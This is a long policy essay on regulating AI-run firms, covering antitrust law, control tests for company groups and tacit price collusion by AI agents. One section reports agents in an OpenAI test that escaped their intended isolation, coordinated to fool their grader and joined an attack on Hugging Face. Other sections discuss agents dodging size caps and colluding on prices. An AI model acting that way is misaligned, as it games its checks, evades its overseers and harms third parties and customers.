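American voters want restraint on AI. In a CNBC survey reported by UA.News, 52% of registered voters said companies should pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passes rules, and 32% disagreed. Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good. It is less clear how many would change their vote over AI. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites exit polling in which 56% called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their choice, while HR NEWS reports pre-election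 polls in which AI ranked low among voters' concerns.

Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to decide less, as laws grow too complex to follow without AI, officials depend on AI advice, and automated police make protest futile. None of this has happened in a democracy yet, so Arbel and colleagues are right about the present. Their reply is weakest for a later period in which AI-run firms already supply much of the government's revenue and staff. Norway built its institutions before it found oil. The comparable policy would be to pass the limits, and require governments to keep a second supplier for essential services, while voters still have the power they have now.

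### Telling capture from persuasion

A regulator that agrees with an industry is not necessarily captured, since it may have heard a good argument. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss define capture more narrowly, in a passage quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture*. Regulation must consistently or repeatedly turn from the public interest towards the industry's interest, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". The hardest part of applying this definition is identifying the public interest, because people disagree about it. A commentary in ProMarket suggests using the legislature's purpose as one benchmark, because courts already compare officials' decisions with it.

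Most evidence of capture is correlational, as Carpenter and Moss (2014) acknowledge in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*. Stigler's evidence on lorry weight limits is an example. Carrigan and Coglianese note that states with long railway journeys may also have had fewer people, and heavy lorries are less dangerous on empty roads. The same pattern of weight limits would then appear whether railways had captured the legislature or legislators had cared about safety.

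New York's RAISE Act is a good test of the distinction. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After the industry lobbied against the bill, the governor and legislators agreed to cut these limits to $1 million and $3 million. That looks like capture, but the change also brought the law closer to California's. A single standard is a reasonable goal, and companies may have argued for it openly and well.

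A single decision cannot show whether companies have captured the regulator, but a series of decisions might. From January 2027 the state will receive incident reports and decide how to respond to them. If companies have only persuaded officials, the officials can be expected to give reasons that outsiders can check and to change course when the facts change. The pattern would look much more like capture if officials repeatedly found violations without fining anyone, were more lenient with companies that lobbied than with others that had similar incidents, and then went to work for the companies they had favored.

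## Whether the law reaches a firm that grows without mergers or exclusion

Governments may have no rule that limits an AI-run firm that never buys a competitor or shuts one out, although the sceptics assume there is one worth capturing. Merger control covers only acquisitions, and the one cap that stopped a large company's organic growth applied to a single disgraced bank. The remaining laws, against monopolisation in the United States and abuse of dominance in the European Union, let a firm grow to any size by winning customers.

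### The two elements of monopolisation

Section 2 of the Sherman Act makes it an offence to "monopolize" any part of trade but leaves the word undefined, so judges have had to define it.

In 1945 a federal appeals court ruled on the Aluminum Company of America (Alcoa), which made about 90% of the new aluminium ingot sold in the United States. Judge Learned Hand thought that 90% was enough for a monopoly, that 60% was doubtful and that 33% was certainly too little. He accepted that a firm might win its market through skill, and wrote that a successful competitor "must not be turned upon when he wins". But he ruled against Alcoa because it had repeatedly expanded its capacity ahead of demand, so that any newcomer would face a company ready to supply the whole market. The ruling is the closest American courts have come to condemning organic growth.

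The Supreme Court set out the modern test for illegal monopolization in *United States v. Grinnell* (1966). A plaintiff must show that a firm has monopoly power in a market, and that it deliberately gained or kept that power by something other than "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". Grinnell had 87% of the market for a type of burglar and fire alarm service. It had bought several competitors, so the Court did not have to decide how the test applies to a firm that had bought none.

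In the 1970s, FTC staff tried Hand's reasoning again when they accused the chemical company DuPont of attempted monopolisation. DuPont had a cheaper way of making titanium dioxide, the white pigment in paint, and was building enough capacity to supply most of the growth in demand. The commissioners dismissed the case in 1980, mainly because they found the expansion a reasonable use of a real cost advantage. DuPont is a close proxy for an AI-run firm that grows because its agents cut costs.

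In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a customer of a rival telephone company complained that Verizon had not properly shared its network with competitors. The Supreme Court ruled for Verizon. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that having a monopoly and charging monopoly prices is lawful in itself, because the hope of such prices encourages firms to take risks and innovate.

### Dominance in Europe

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026) start from the same principle. A firm may become dominant on its merits, but it then has a "special responsibility" not to distort competition. Officials ask whether the firm dominates a market, whether its conduct distorts competition there, and whether that conduct is objectively justified.

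A firm is dominant if it can act largely independently of its competitors and customers. A lasting market share of 50% or more is normally sufficient evidence of dominance. Dominance is generally unlikely below 40%, though the Commission may still find it where customers depend on the firm or rivals have little spare capacity. In fast-growing markets with short innovation cycles, a high share may mean less because it may not last.

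The special responsibility means that a firm that becomes dominant can break the law without changing its behaviour. A small shop chain may ask a supplier to deal with nobody else, but the same request from a dominant chain may be an abuse. According to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Publishes Landmark Guidelines on Exclusionary Abuses by Dominant Companies* (2026), the Commission presumes that exclusive dealing by a dominant firm is harmful unless the firm shows otherwise. An AI agent that had used such contracts since its firm was tiny would need to notice when they became legally risky, which would depend on how officials defined the market.

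The final text is milder than the Commission's 2024 draft and relies less on presumptions of harm, according to White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines*. Abbott (2026) still objects in *Competing Too Well* that the Commission has considerable room to decide when vigorous competition becomes unlawful exclusion. That discretion might help officials deal with an unfamiliar kind of firm, but they would still have to identify some conduct other than growth.

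### An AI-run firm that wins on price

Suppose customers buy 10 million boxes of candles a year. Existing makers spend $10 on each box and compete hard, so they charge about $10. An AI-run newcomer wastes less and bargains better, so it spends $7 on each box. It charges $9, wins 80% of the market and earns $16 million a year. It has bought no competitor and signed no exclusive contracts.

An American plaintiff might well prove the first element, monopoly power, since courts usually infer it from a lasting share above about 70% if newcomers face real barriers. The firm would reply that its rivals could reopen their factories as soon as its price passed $10. But the case would fail on the second element, because the firm charges more than its own costs and wins by being more efficient. In Europe the firm would probably be dominant, but its low price would still be lawful.

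The two systems differ more once the firm changes its prices. If it charged $6, it would lose at least $8 million a year. An American plaintiff would have to show that the firm could recoup this loss later, and would probably fail if rivals could return at a price of $10. The EU's Court of Justice presumes an abuse when a dominant firm charges less than its average variable cost, which counts only the costs that rise with output. It held in 2009 that the Commission need not prove that the firm could recoup its losses. If more than $6 of the $7 went on wax, wicks and packaging, a price of $6 would probably be illegal in Europe.

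Suppose instead that the rivals scrapped their factories and the firm raised its price to $12. In the United States, the increase would be lawful under *Trinko*. In the EU, an excessive price can itself be an abuse, although authorities seldom bring such cases because they have to work out what a fair price would be.

An AI-run firm whose agents avoided these mistakes could keep its 80%. It would gain little by reinvesting $16 million a year in candles, because it already has most of the market, but it could use the money to grow the same way in soap and then in towels. Competition authorities would judge its position separately in each market. If it won 30% of every market, it would hold about 30% of the economy while staying below the 40% share at which the Commission begins to expect dominance. The Commission lists "capital strength" among the possible barriers to entry, so the firm's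 wealth could help prove that it dominated candles, but wealth spread over many markets would not be an offence on its own.

### What happened when Google lost

Google lost two monopolisation cases because the government did prove exclusionary conduct. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained its monopoly in search by paying browser developers, phone makers and mobile networks billions of dollars to make it the default. He decided the remedies in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025):

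- Google may not sign exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, Chrome browser, Assistant or Gemini app.
- It must give qualified competitors some of its search data and sell them search results while they build their own technology.
- It may still pay to have its products installed or promoted, because Mehta feared that a ban would cripple some of the companies it pays.
- It keeps Chrome, which he found it had not used to carry out the illegal restraints.

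The order lasts six years, while the plaintiffs had wanted up to ten and Google had wanted three. Mehta also refused to make Google report its investments in AI companies, the proposal that Barnett criticised. But he applied the ban on exclusive contracts to Google's AI products, partly to keep its dominance in search from spreading to generative AI. A similar order could stop an AI-run firm from using illegal advantages in one market to win another.

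The second case concerned the software that places advertisements on websites. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally tied its ad server, which websites use to manage their advertising space, to AdX, its exchange for auctioning that space. The government asked her to make Google sell AdX. She refused on 2 September 2026, and the court unsealed her reasons two weeks later.

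The judge instead ordered Google to end the tie, send real-time bids from AdX to competing ad servers and let websites set different minimum prices on different exchanges, according to National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case*. The government's own expert estimated that ending one of Google's pricing rules would cut the exchange's fee from 20% to about 16.6%. A monitor with access to Google's staff, documents and source code will check compliance for six years, rather than the 15 the government sought.

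Brinkema applied a test from the 2001 Microsoft appeal that requires a "significant causal connection" between the illegal conduct and the monopoly before a court breaks up a company. She found that lawful causes, including years of investment and acquisitions that regulators had cleared, had contributed substantially to Google's position. She also noted that nobody had identified a suitable buyer and that comparable migrations had taken five to eight years, whereas Google could carry out the conduct rules within 15 months.

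A firm's legitimate success therefore protects it against both liability and a break-up. If the candle maker had won most of its customers on price and a few through exclusive contracts, a court would probably cancel the contracts and leave the firm with most of its market. Brinkema also rejected a proposal to put half of Google's net revenue from the two products into escrow. The order would have left Google less money to reinvest, which matters more here than who owns one exchange.

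The Department of Justice (2026) called the outcome substantial relief, although its lawyers had argued that conduct rules alone would turn the court and the plaintiffs into "ad tech bureaucrats". Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, thinks the two rulings together change very little about Google's monopolies. Koenig (2026) reports in *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* that, almost a year after his final order in the search case, Mehta said he was worried by delays in preparing the remedies.

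Europe has relied more on fines. Axios' *Google won't be forced to break up its ads business* (2026) puts the total against Google at more than $10 billion over several years, including $3.5 billion over advertising technology in September 2025. That fine was less than 1% of its parent company's 2025 revenue. The Commission also ordered Google to address its conflicts of interest and could still force a sale if Google's plan fell short, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*.

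### Limits that do not depend on fault

Some reformers wanted to drop the requirement of wrongful conduct. In 1968 a task force appointed by President Johnson proposed a law for industries in which four or fewer firms held at least 70% of sales. The law would have let courts reduce each leading firm's share to 12%, even if the firm had done nothing wrong.

Senator Philip Hart introduced the Industrial Reorganization Act in 1972 and again in 1973. His bill would have presumed monopoly power if a company earned more than 15% a year on its net worth, after tax, for five years running, if competitors had not seriously competed on price for three years, or if four or fewer companies made at least half the sales in a market. A new commission would have drawn up plans to reorganise industries, and a special court would have ordered the changes. Companies could have defended themselves by showing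 that their power came only from valid patents or that a break-up would lose substantial economies. Opponents said the bill would punish success, and Congress never passed it.

Hart's profit test is the most relevant to AI-run firms, because a firm needs a high return on capital to outgrow the economy through reinvestment, however many markets it operates in. The candle maker would have met the test if it earned its $16 million on capital of $32 million, a return of 50%. The defence based on economies might also be weaker for an AI-run firm, because two successor companies could each run copies of the same agents and perhaps keep most of the cost advantage. But a firm could evade the test by spending heavily on new software and reporting the cost as an expense, which would lower its profit.

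California's new monopolisation law does not revive this idea. The state's existing antitrust law covered only businesses acting together (CalMatters, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the COMPETE Act on 30 September 2026 to add conduct by a single firm from January 2027. Early versions would have gone beyond federal law. According to ICLE's *Competing Against Competition*, they made it optional to consider whether a firm could recoup its losses or whether an equally efficient competitor could survive, so the candle maker's $6 price would have been easier to challenge.

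Lawmakers then narrowed the bill. The final version requires proof of "substantial market power" and allows only the state attorney general and district attorneys to sue over single-firm conduct, according to National Law Review's *California's Monopolization Act Passes Go* (2026). The American Economic Liberties Project's *COMPETE Act Passes California Legislature Stripped of Its Teeth* argues that communities will have less protection against single-firm monopolies than before. Others may disagree, but neither side claims the Act makes growth itself illegal.

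The EU's Digital Markets Act comes closer to regulating firms for their size, without proof of wrongdoing. It covers ten kinds of digital service, including search engines, marketplaces, operating systems and virtual assistants. The Commission presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, and the company has either had EU revenue of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years or has a market value of at least €75 billion. A gatekeeper may not, for example, rank its own products above rivals' in its search results. If a gatekeeper systematically breaks the rules, the Commission can temporarily ban it from making acquisitions or order it to sell businesses.

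Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act of 2024 also works by designation. The Competition and Markets Authority can give a company "strategic market status" if it has entrenched market power and a strategic position in a digital activity, and revenue above either £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in Britain. In October 2025 the authority designated Google for search, and Apple and Google for their mobile platforms. The authority does not have to prove misconduct, but it has to investigate each activity, which is slower than applying a threshold.

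| Rule | What triggers it | Must officials prove misconduct? | Would it apply to the candle maker at $9 a box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US monopolisation | Monopoly power in one market | Yes | No |
| EU abuse of dominance | Dominance in one market | Yes | No |
| California's COMPETE Act | Substantial market power | Yes | No |
| Hart's bill (never passed) | High profits, little price competition or a concentrated market | No | Yes |
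| EU Digital Markets Act | Size of certain digital services | No | No |
| UK strategic market status | Revenue and entrenched power in a digital activity | No | No |

An AI-run marketplace could fall under the last two. It would then face duties but could still grow, and those duties can be slow to take effect. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) counted 56 formal requests under the EU law for one mobile platform to work with other companies' products, and none of the requests had produced a working solution.

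### Would punishing success discourage an AI?

The usual defence of this gap in the law is that penalising firms for success would discourage people from trying to succeed. For an AI-run firm, this defence combines claims about effort, investment and prices, and AI weakens only the claim about effort.

As with taxes, an agent told to maximise profit would keep working, but its owner and the model's developer might invest less if they expected a court to take the business away as soon as it succeeded.

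A limit on market share could also make the firm compete less. Suppose the candle maker could win half the market at $9.90 a box, and the law punished any share above 50%. It would raise its price to $9.90 and earn $14.5 million, only $1.5 million less than before. Customers would pay $7.5 million more a year, because 5 million boxes would cost 90 cents more and buyers of another 3 million would go back to paying rivals $10. A human manager might do the same, but an agent that could forecast its share precisely would probably keep it closer to the limit.

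The objection is much weaker against a rule that applies only to enormous firms. A restriction that starts at 1% of the economy would hardly deter someone from opening an AI-run candle business. Hand had a reason for such limits that did not depend on prices. He believed that Congress in 1890 wanted to end great concentrations of capital because of "the helplessness of the individual before them". Later courts have largely set that purpose aside, so lawmakers would have to restore it explicitly.

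### What would settle the question

The law is mostly settled, since no current American or EU competition rule forbids a firm from growing by serving customers better. Appeals may still change how courts treat firms that grew partly this way and partly through mergers or exclusion. The D.C. Circuit will hear the Google search and Meta cases in January 2027 (Perlman 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*). Google says the government is attacking dominance the company earned (Koenig 2026, *Google Makes Last DC Circ. Push Against DOJ's Search Win*). If Google wins, antitrust law could become harder to apply even to firms that sign exclusive contracts. A loss for Google will not put firms without such contracts at greater risk.

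It is not yet known whether AI-run firms could become very large without acquisitions or exclusion. Researchers could test this as such firms grow by estimating how much of each one's growth came from buying rivals, how much from contracts or tactics that courts would condemn, and how much from lower costs and reinvested profit. If lower costs and reinvested profit explained little of the growth, merger control and monopolisation law would cover most of the danger. If they explained much of it, only a cap, a tax or a licence tied to size could slow these firms. Such estimates will be difficult because exclusion and efficiency reinforce each other. Google's exclusive contracts brought it more searches, and the data from those searches helped it improve its search engine, which made it a more attractive default.

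## When many agents count as one firm

A size cap, a progressive tax or a licence tied to size works only if officials know what to measure. If the law measured each company separately, an owner with five companies would get five allowances. Legislators addressed this problem long before AI with control tests, rules for deciding when several entities count as one. These tests work well when the entities share an owner, but badly when the entities have different owners and copies of the same AI model make the decisions.

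### Six existing tests

For merger filings under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, the party to a deal is the ultimate parent, meaning the person or entity that nobody else controls, together with everything it controls. A person or entity controls a corporation if it holds at least 50% of the voting shares or has a contractual right to appoint at least half of the directors. It controls a partnership if it has a right to at least half of the profits, or of the assets if the business closes.

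Under EU competition law, several companies form a single economic unit if a parent exercises decisive influence over how its subsidiaries behave. In *Akzo Nobel* (2009), the Court of Justice confirmed that competition authorities may presume this influence when the parent owns all or nearly all of a subsidiary, though the parent can rebut the presumption. The size of the unit matters because a fine can reach 10% of the whole group's yearly turnover.

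**Banking.** Under the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, a company controls a bank if it holds at least 25% of any class of voting shares or can choose most of the directors. The Federal Reserve can also find control without either of these if the company has a "controlling influence" over the bank. Since 2020, its rules have listed facts that create a presumption of control. For example, the Fed presumes that a company with at least 15% of a bank's votes controls it if business between them makes up at least 2% of the bank's revenue or expenses. A contract that lets one company direct another's general management can also create the presumption.

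**Commodity markets.** American regulators limit how many futures contracts (agreements to buy or sell later at a set price) one trader may hold in goods such as wheat. They add together all the accounts in which a person owns at least 10% or controls the trading. People who trade under an express or implied agreement count as one trader. Someone with stakes in several funds that use substantially identical strategies must add those holdings together, even if each stake is small.

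For tax purposes, American companies form a controlled group, and must share certain allowances, if a parent holds at least 80% of the others. They also form one if five or fewer people together hold more than half of every company, counting only each person's smallest stake in any of them.

**Cash deposits.** American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. Splitting a deposit into smaller ones to avoid the report is a crime, even if the money came from a legal source. The crime depends on the depositor's purpose, so prosecutors do not have to trace a chain of ownership.

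### Dividing $50 billion among five companies

Suppose Congress capped AI-run firms at $10 billion in assets and borrowed one of these tests to define a firm. Five companies hold $10 billion each, and copies of one model run all of them. The copies share the goal of increasing the five companies' combined wealth. In a one-owner group, a holding company owns all five. In a five-owner group, five unrelated people own one each. None of these people chose the shared goal, which came from the model's training.

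| Test | One-owner group | Five-owner group |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimate parent | One firm, since the parent owns 100% of each company | Five firms, each with its own ultimate parent |
| Single economic unit | One firm, by presumption | Five firms, since no parent links them |
| Controlling influence | One firm, since 100% exceeds 25% | Five firms, unless someone directs them all |
| Commodity positions | One firm, unless the companies trade independently | Five firms, unless they have an agreement |
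| Controlled group | One firm, since 100% exceeds 80% | Five firms, since the owners have no shares in common |
| Splitting deposits | An offence if the owner divided the business to avoid the cap | No offence, since nobody divided anything |

Most of the tests count the one-owner group as a single firm with $50 billion, five times the cap. EU officials would need further evidence if the owner were a private individual instead of a holding company, because the Court of Justice held in 2003 that ownership by one person or family does not by itself make two companies a single unit. American commodity regulators let companies with a common owner count separately if, among other conditions, they trade using "separately developed and independent trading systems". Companies run by copies of one model would struggle to meet that condition.

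The tests depend little on what the companies do, as the five-owner group shows. Each of the five people owns all of one company and none of the others. The controlled-group rule counts each person's smallest share across the five companies, which is zero, so the companies are not one group. If each person instead held 20% of every company, their shares would add up to 100% and the companies would form one group, even if their agents had nothing in common.

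The tests fail here because each one requires a person who links the companies through shares, a contract, an agreement or a plan. The five-owner group has no such person. Its companies act together because their agents pursue the same goal. Human-run franchises are a partial parallel, since thousands of separately owned restaurants may follow one manual, yet merger and tax law generally treats each owner's business as separate. But a franchisee wants his own restaurant to do well and would not give up sales to help another. The five agents might give up one company's sales if that increased the group's total.

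The closest existing rule covers people who buy control of a bank. American regulators can treat buyers as one if they act "in concert", which includes knowing, parallel action towards a common goal even without an express agreement. That definition fits the five agents well but not their owners, who know nothing of the plan. The law has not settled when an agent's information counts as its owner's knowledge.

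Whether this gap matters depends on the purpose of the cap. Each of the five people holds $10 billion, so a cap meant to limit human fortunes has worked. If legislators wanted to limit the resources that serve any one AI goal, the cap has failed, because the $50 billion serving one goal is five times the limit.

### Companies whose controllers nobody knows

Even when a group has one owner, officials can apply a test only if they can find that owner. LoPucki argues in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that governments, particularly in the United States, cannot tell who controls the companies they charter. American states compete to sell charters, and companies can easily move to another state or country. He expects this competition to end in no meaningful regulation, because companies choose their regulator.

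His main concern is the algorithmic entity, a legal entity with no human controller. He builds on law professor Shawn Bayern's argument that anyone can in effect give an algorithm legal personhood by putting it in control of a limited liability company. The algorithm could then use the company's rights to own property, make contracts and spend money on political campaigns. It could also form more companies and put other algorithms in charge of them. If several such companies had no human or corporate parent, each would be its own ultimate parent, and an ownership test would not treat them as one firm.

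Bayern's route is legally uncertain because, under the uniform company statute that many states have adopted, a limited liability company generally dissolves after 90 days without members. The best-known AI-run businesses so far are openly owned shops, not the criminal ventures that LoPucki feared, although a successful hidden criminal venture would not appear in the evidence.

### Would agents with the same goal pool their assets?

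Arbel and colleagues expect registration and funding costs to discourage owners from forming huge numbers of A-corps, noting that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. This is a good answer to the worry about a million tiny companies, but the cost would be negligible for five large ones. If registration and audits cost each company $10,000 a year, the five would pay $50,000 on assets of $50 billion. Human-run groups often find extra companies worthwhile, and JPMorgan had more than 3,000 subsidiaries in 2012.

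Their stronger argument concerns trust between agents. If a copy of Claude controls an A-corp's money and wants all copies, taken together, to help users and improve the lives of farmed animals, it can safely give another copy full control, because that copy would spend the money in the same way. If it wants to do these things itself, it should not share control, because every other copy would try to take the money for its own projects. Agents would therefore share an A-corp only if they had common goals, so the number of A-corps would roughly match the number of distinct goals.

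This shows that agents with a common goal can safely pool their assets, but not that they will. Under a cap, pooling would put the five companies over the limit, and they would lose little by staying separate because each agent already expects the others to use their money well. The agents also could not merge the companies without the owners' consent. Similarly, when the twins in the story by Arbel and colleagues share a goal, Anna may give all her property to Betty before a court can seize it. Creditors can sometimes reverse such transfers, but a company that stays under a cap owes its creditors nothing extra.

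Arbel and colleagues' argument about selection is more reassuring. They expect agents that care about their own A-corp to run it better, and such A-corps to outcompete the rest. Copies of one model in five companies would then become rivals. Owners' instructions might have the same effect. If five copies were each told to "maximise this company's profit", their goals would conflict because "this company" would mean a different company for each copy. The five-owner group is dangerous only if the agents' training or instructions give them a goal that extends beyond their own company. Arbel and colleagues have no data on how often that would happen.

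### What about 1,200 OpenAI agents did

Some evidence comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Roughly 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

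The agents' organisation is more relevant here than the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete, so they worked together on ways to fool the program that graded them. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators sampled at random had received work that traced back to it. The agents developed conventions for claiming and vetoing work on shared tools. Some ran experiments that risked failing their own task to give the others information. Of the 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

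Unlike the managers of competing firms, these agents had all been launched by one company in one test, and they had no separate owners, customers or property. They also faced the same obstacle, so helping another agent often helped their own task. The test included several models, but one internal OpenAI model was the main one involved, so the investigators cannot separate the effect of a shared model from the effect of a shared problem. The agents also had a channel for communicating, and their cooperation sometimes broke down into conflict. The investigators relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, and METR warns that this AI was often unreliable.

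The incident does show that agents can act as a group and make sacrifices for it, even when they have separate tasks and their developer intended to isolate them. A regulator should therefore not accept that two companies are independent just because their owners set up the agents separately.

### Counting by model, developer or computing supplier

Lawmakers could count all the companies that run on one model as a single firm. California's $20 minimum wage for fast-food workers, in force since April 2024, uses a similar method. It applies to chains with at least 60 outlets nationwide, and separately owned franchises count towards the total if they share a brand. Reaching 60 outlets only triggers a duty to pay the higher wage, whereas a cap applied this way would stop firms from growing because unrelated firms had grown. If 100,000 small shops with $100,000 each ran on one model, they would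 together reach the $10 billion limit, and none could expand. Since most deployments seem to depend on three model providers, most AI-run firms would fall into three groups.

Counting by model would also miss some agents that act together. Arbel and colleagues note that agents built on different companies' models can cooperate closely. An agent can also change gradually as its developer updates the model and its owner rewrites the instructions, with no obvious point at which it becomes a different agent. Its behaviour may not reveal its goal either, since two agents may act alike for different reasons or act differently in pursuit of the same goal.

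Another option is to group companies by the developer whose model they use. American securities law offers a precedent, since it considers who makes decisions as well as who owns shares. A fund manager that can vote its clients' shares must generally count them together when it reports large holdings. A developer that could direct how its model ran every customer's business would have similar power. But a developer that only rents out a model normally does not decide what a shop buys or whom it hires, so adding up its customers' assets would greatly overstate its control.

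Grouping agents by their computing supplier would be even cruder. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together provide more than half of the world's rented cloud computing, and fierce rivals often use the same supplier. Suppliers are more useful as a source of information, because they know which accounts pay for large amounts of computing, though not what goals the agents pursue.

A narrower rule could borrow from the commodity regulators. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) discusses registers for the most capable models and for autonomous agents. If each agent's entry named its model, officials could list the large firms that use the same one. The law could then treat firms with more than, say, $1 billion in assets as one firm if they share a model, unless they show that their agents have separate instructions, no common memory and no private way to communicate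 with each other.

Financial records would help test that presumption. Agents trying to increase the companies' total wealth would have reason to move money to whichever company could grow fastest, through cheap loans or goods sold below the market price. An auditor could find such deals without reading a model's goals. Finding none would be weaker evidence, since the companies could also help each other by staying out of each other's markets.

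### An experiment that could decide it

Researchers could have copies of one model run separate companies with different owners and trade with each other. In some runs, they would tell each agent to serve its own owner, and in others they would give the agents a shared goal. They would also vary whether the agents could communicate, and use a mixture of models in some markets. The main measure would be how much profit an agent gave up to benefit another company.

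If copies of a model helped each other only when their instructions gave them a common goal, ownership tests and a check on instructions would cover most cases. If they helped each other against their owners' instructions, and did so more than agents built on different models, lawmakers would have a good reason to count companies that run the same model as one firm. If agents cooperated just as readily across models, that rule would miss much of the problem, and officials would do better to look for communication and unusual transfers between companies. A laboratory result might not hold for firms with billions of dollars at stake, so officials would also need to examine the dealings of real AI-run firms once some grew large.

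## Pricing agents that collude without agreeing

Agents in separate companies can act together without sharing a goal. An agent set to maximize only its own company's profit may learn that rivals retaliate against price cuts, and so keep its price high. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices above the competitive level by adjusting to one another without an agreement. Several small firms could share a monopolist's profit this way, and competition law might not stop them because it mostly punishes agreements.

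### Why a price cut may not pay

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a conference paper, uses a market with two sellers whose products are similar but not identical. Each unit costs $1 to make. In each round, both sellers set a price, and a formula gives the number of units each one sells:

sales = 100 × e^((2 − own price)/0.25) / [e^((2 − own price)/0.25) + e^((2 − rival's price)/0.25) + 1]

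A seller loses customers if it charges more than its rival, and some customers buy from neither. At the competitive level, each seller picks its most profitable price given the other's, so both charge about $1.47 and each earns $22.30 a round. A single owner of both products would charge about $1.93 and earn $33.75 a round on each.

Suppose both sellers charge $1.93. A seller that cuts its price to about $1.66 takes many of its rival's customers and earns $41.17 in that round. If the sellers competed only once, each would want to cut, but when they compete every round, the rival can retaliate. In the simplest strategy, called a grim trigger, each seller keeps the high price as long as the other does and charges $1.47 permanently after any cut. A seller that cuts then earns an extra $7.42 in one round and loses $11.45 in every later round.

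Whether the cut pays depends on how patient the seller is. Let δ be the value today of a dollar of profit in the next round. Let C be a seller's profit when both hold the high price, D its profit in the round when it undercuts, and N its profit when both compete. Holding the price is worthwhile if

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N)

In this example the threshold is 7.42/18.87, or about 0.39. A seller will hold the price if it values a dollar in the next round at 39 cents or more.

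Real firms easily meet this condition. A firm that changes its prices daily has a δ of about 0.9997 at an interest rate of 10% a year. If n sellers offered identical products and the cheapest won every customer, the threshold would be 1 − 1/n, so in theory more than 3,000 sellers could sustain a monopoly price.

Human-run sellers seldom collude without an agreement, because they all have to notice a price cut quickly and settle on the same price without discussing it, although many prices between $1.47 and $1.93 would work. Software makes price cuts much easier to notice, because it can check rivals' prices every minute. Experiments are needed to find out whether it can also settle on a shared price without discussion.

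### Experiments with learning programs and language models

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let two simple learning programs set prices in the market described above. Each program kept a score for every price in every situation, usually chose the price with the highest score, and sometimes tried another at random. The programs learned to charge high prices without being told to cooperate. When one cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and both later returned to the high price. Learning to do this took hundreds of thousands of rounds, far too long for a real shop.

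Later work cast doubt on how general the result is. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven standard learning programs in a market where the cheapest seller wins every customer. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings ended near the competitive price. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, examined the worry that sellers might innocently reach high prices by ignoring their rivals' prices when they estimate demand. They proved that sellers who take those prices into account earn more, and that prices become competitive once everyone does so. But the sellers in their model choose the best price for the next round only, so the theorem is weak evidence about how an agent that expects retaliation would behave.

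Language models can look ahead from the start, because their training data includes discussions of price wars. Fish and colleagues (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales, and kept short notes. The researchers ran 21 markets with each of two instructions. Both told the agents to maximise long-run profit. The first also warned them not to undermine profitability, and the second said that a lower price sells more units. Prices ended above the competitive level under both instructions, and profits came close to the monopoly level under the first. The researchers then restarted some runs from an earlier point and replaced one agent's notes with concerns about a price war. That agent set higher prices, which is good evidence that expected retaliation was part of the cause of the high prices.

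The size of the effect depends on the model. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper Chinese model. Under the first instruction, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. Under the second, the average price fell slightly below the competitive level.

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four sellers in a market and varied which company's cheapest model ran each one. Lee measured collusion as the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that the sellers captured. Sellers captured 79% in markets run entirely by Claude, 72% in all-Gemini markets and 24% in all-DeepSeek markets. They captured none in all-GPT markets, because prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled. In Anthropic's shop, another Claude model had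 given discounts to nearly anyone who pressed for one. An agent that gives in to customers who haggle can evidently still avoid a price war with rivals.

### When high prices collapse

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents collude more easily in the laboratory than they would in business, where sellers differ. They ran agents based on the DeepSeek-R1 model in repeated pricing games and changed one feature at a time. To make an agent impatient, they told it to maximise profit over a short horizon.

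| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| One with full price data, one with less | 7% |
| Patient agent against a simple learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| A large and a small version of the same model | 21% |

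The theory predicts the first two drops. The patience condition has to hold for every seller, so one seller with a δ below the threshold will cut its price. Sellers that cannot see price cuts cannot punish them. Differences between sellers are not a reliable check on collusion in general, because in the table's last row the larger model led and the smaller one followed.

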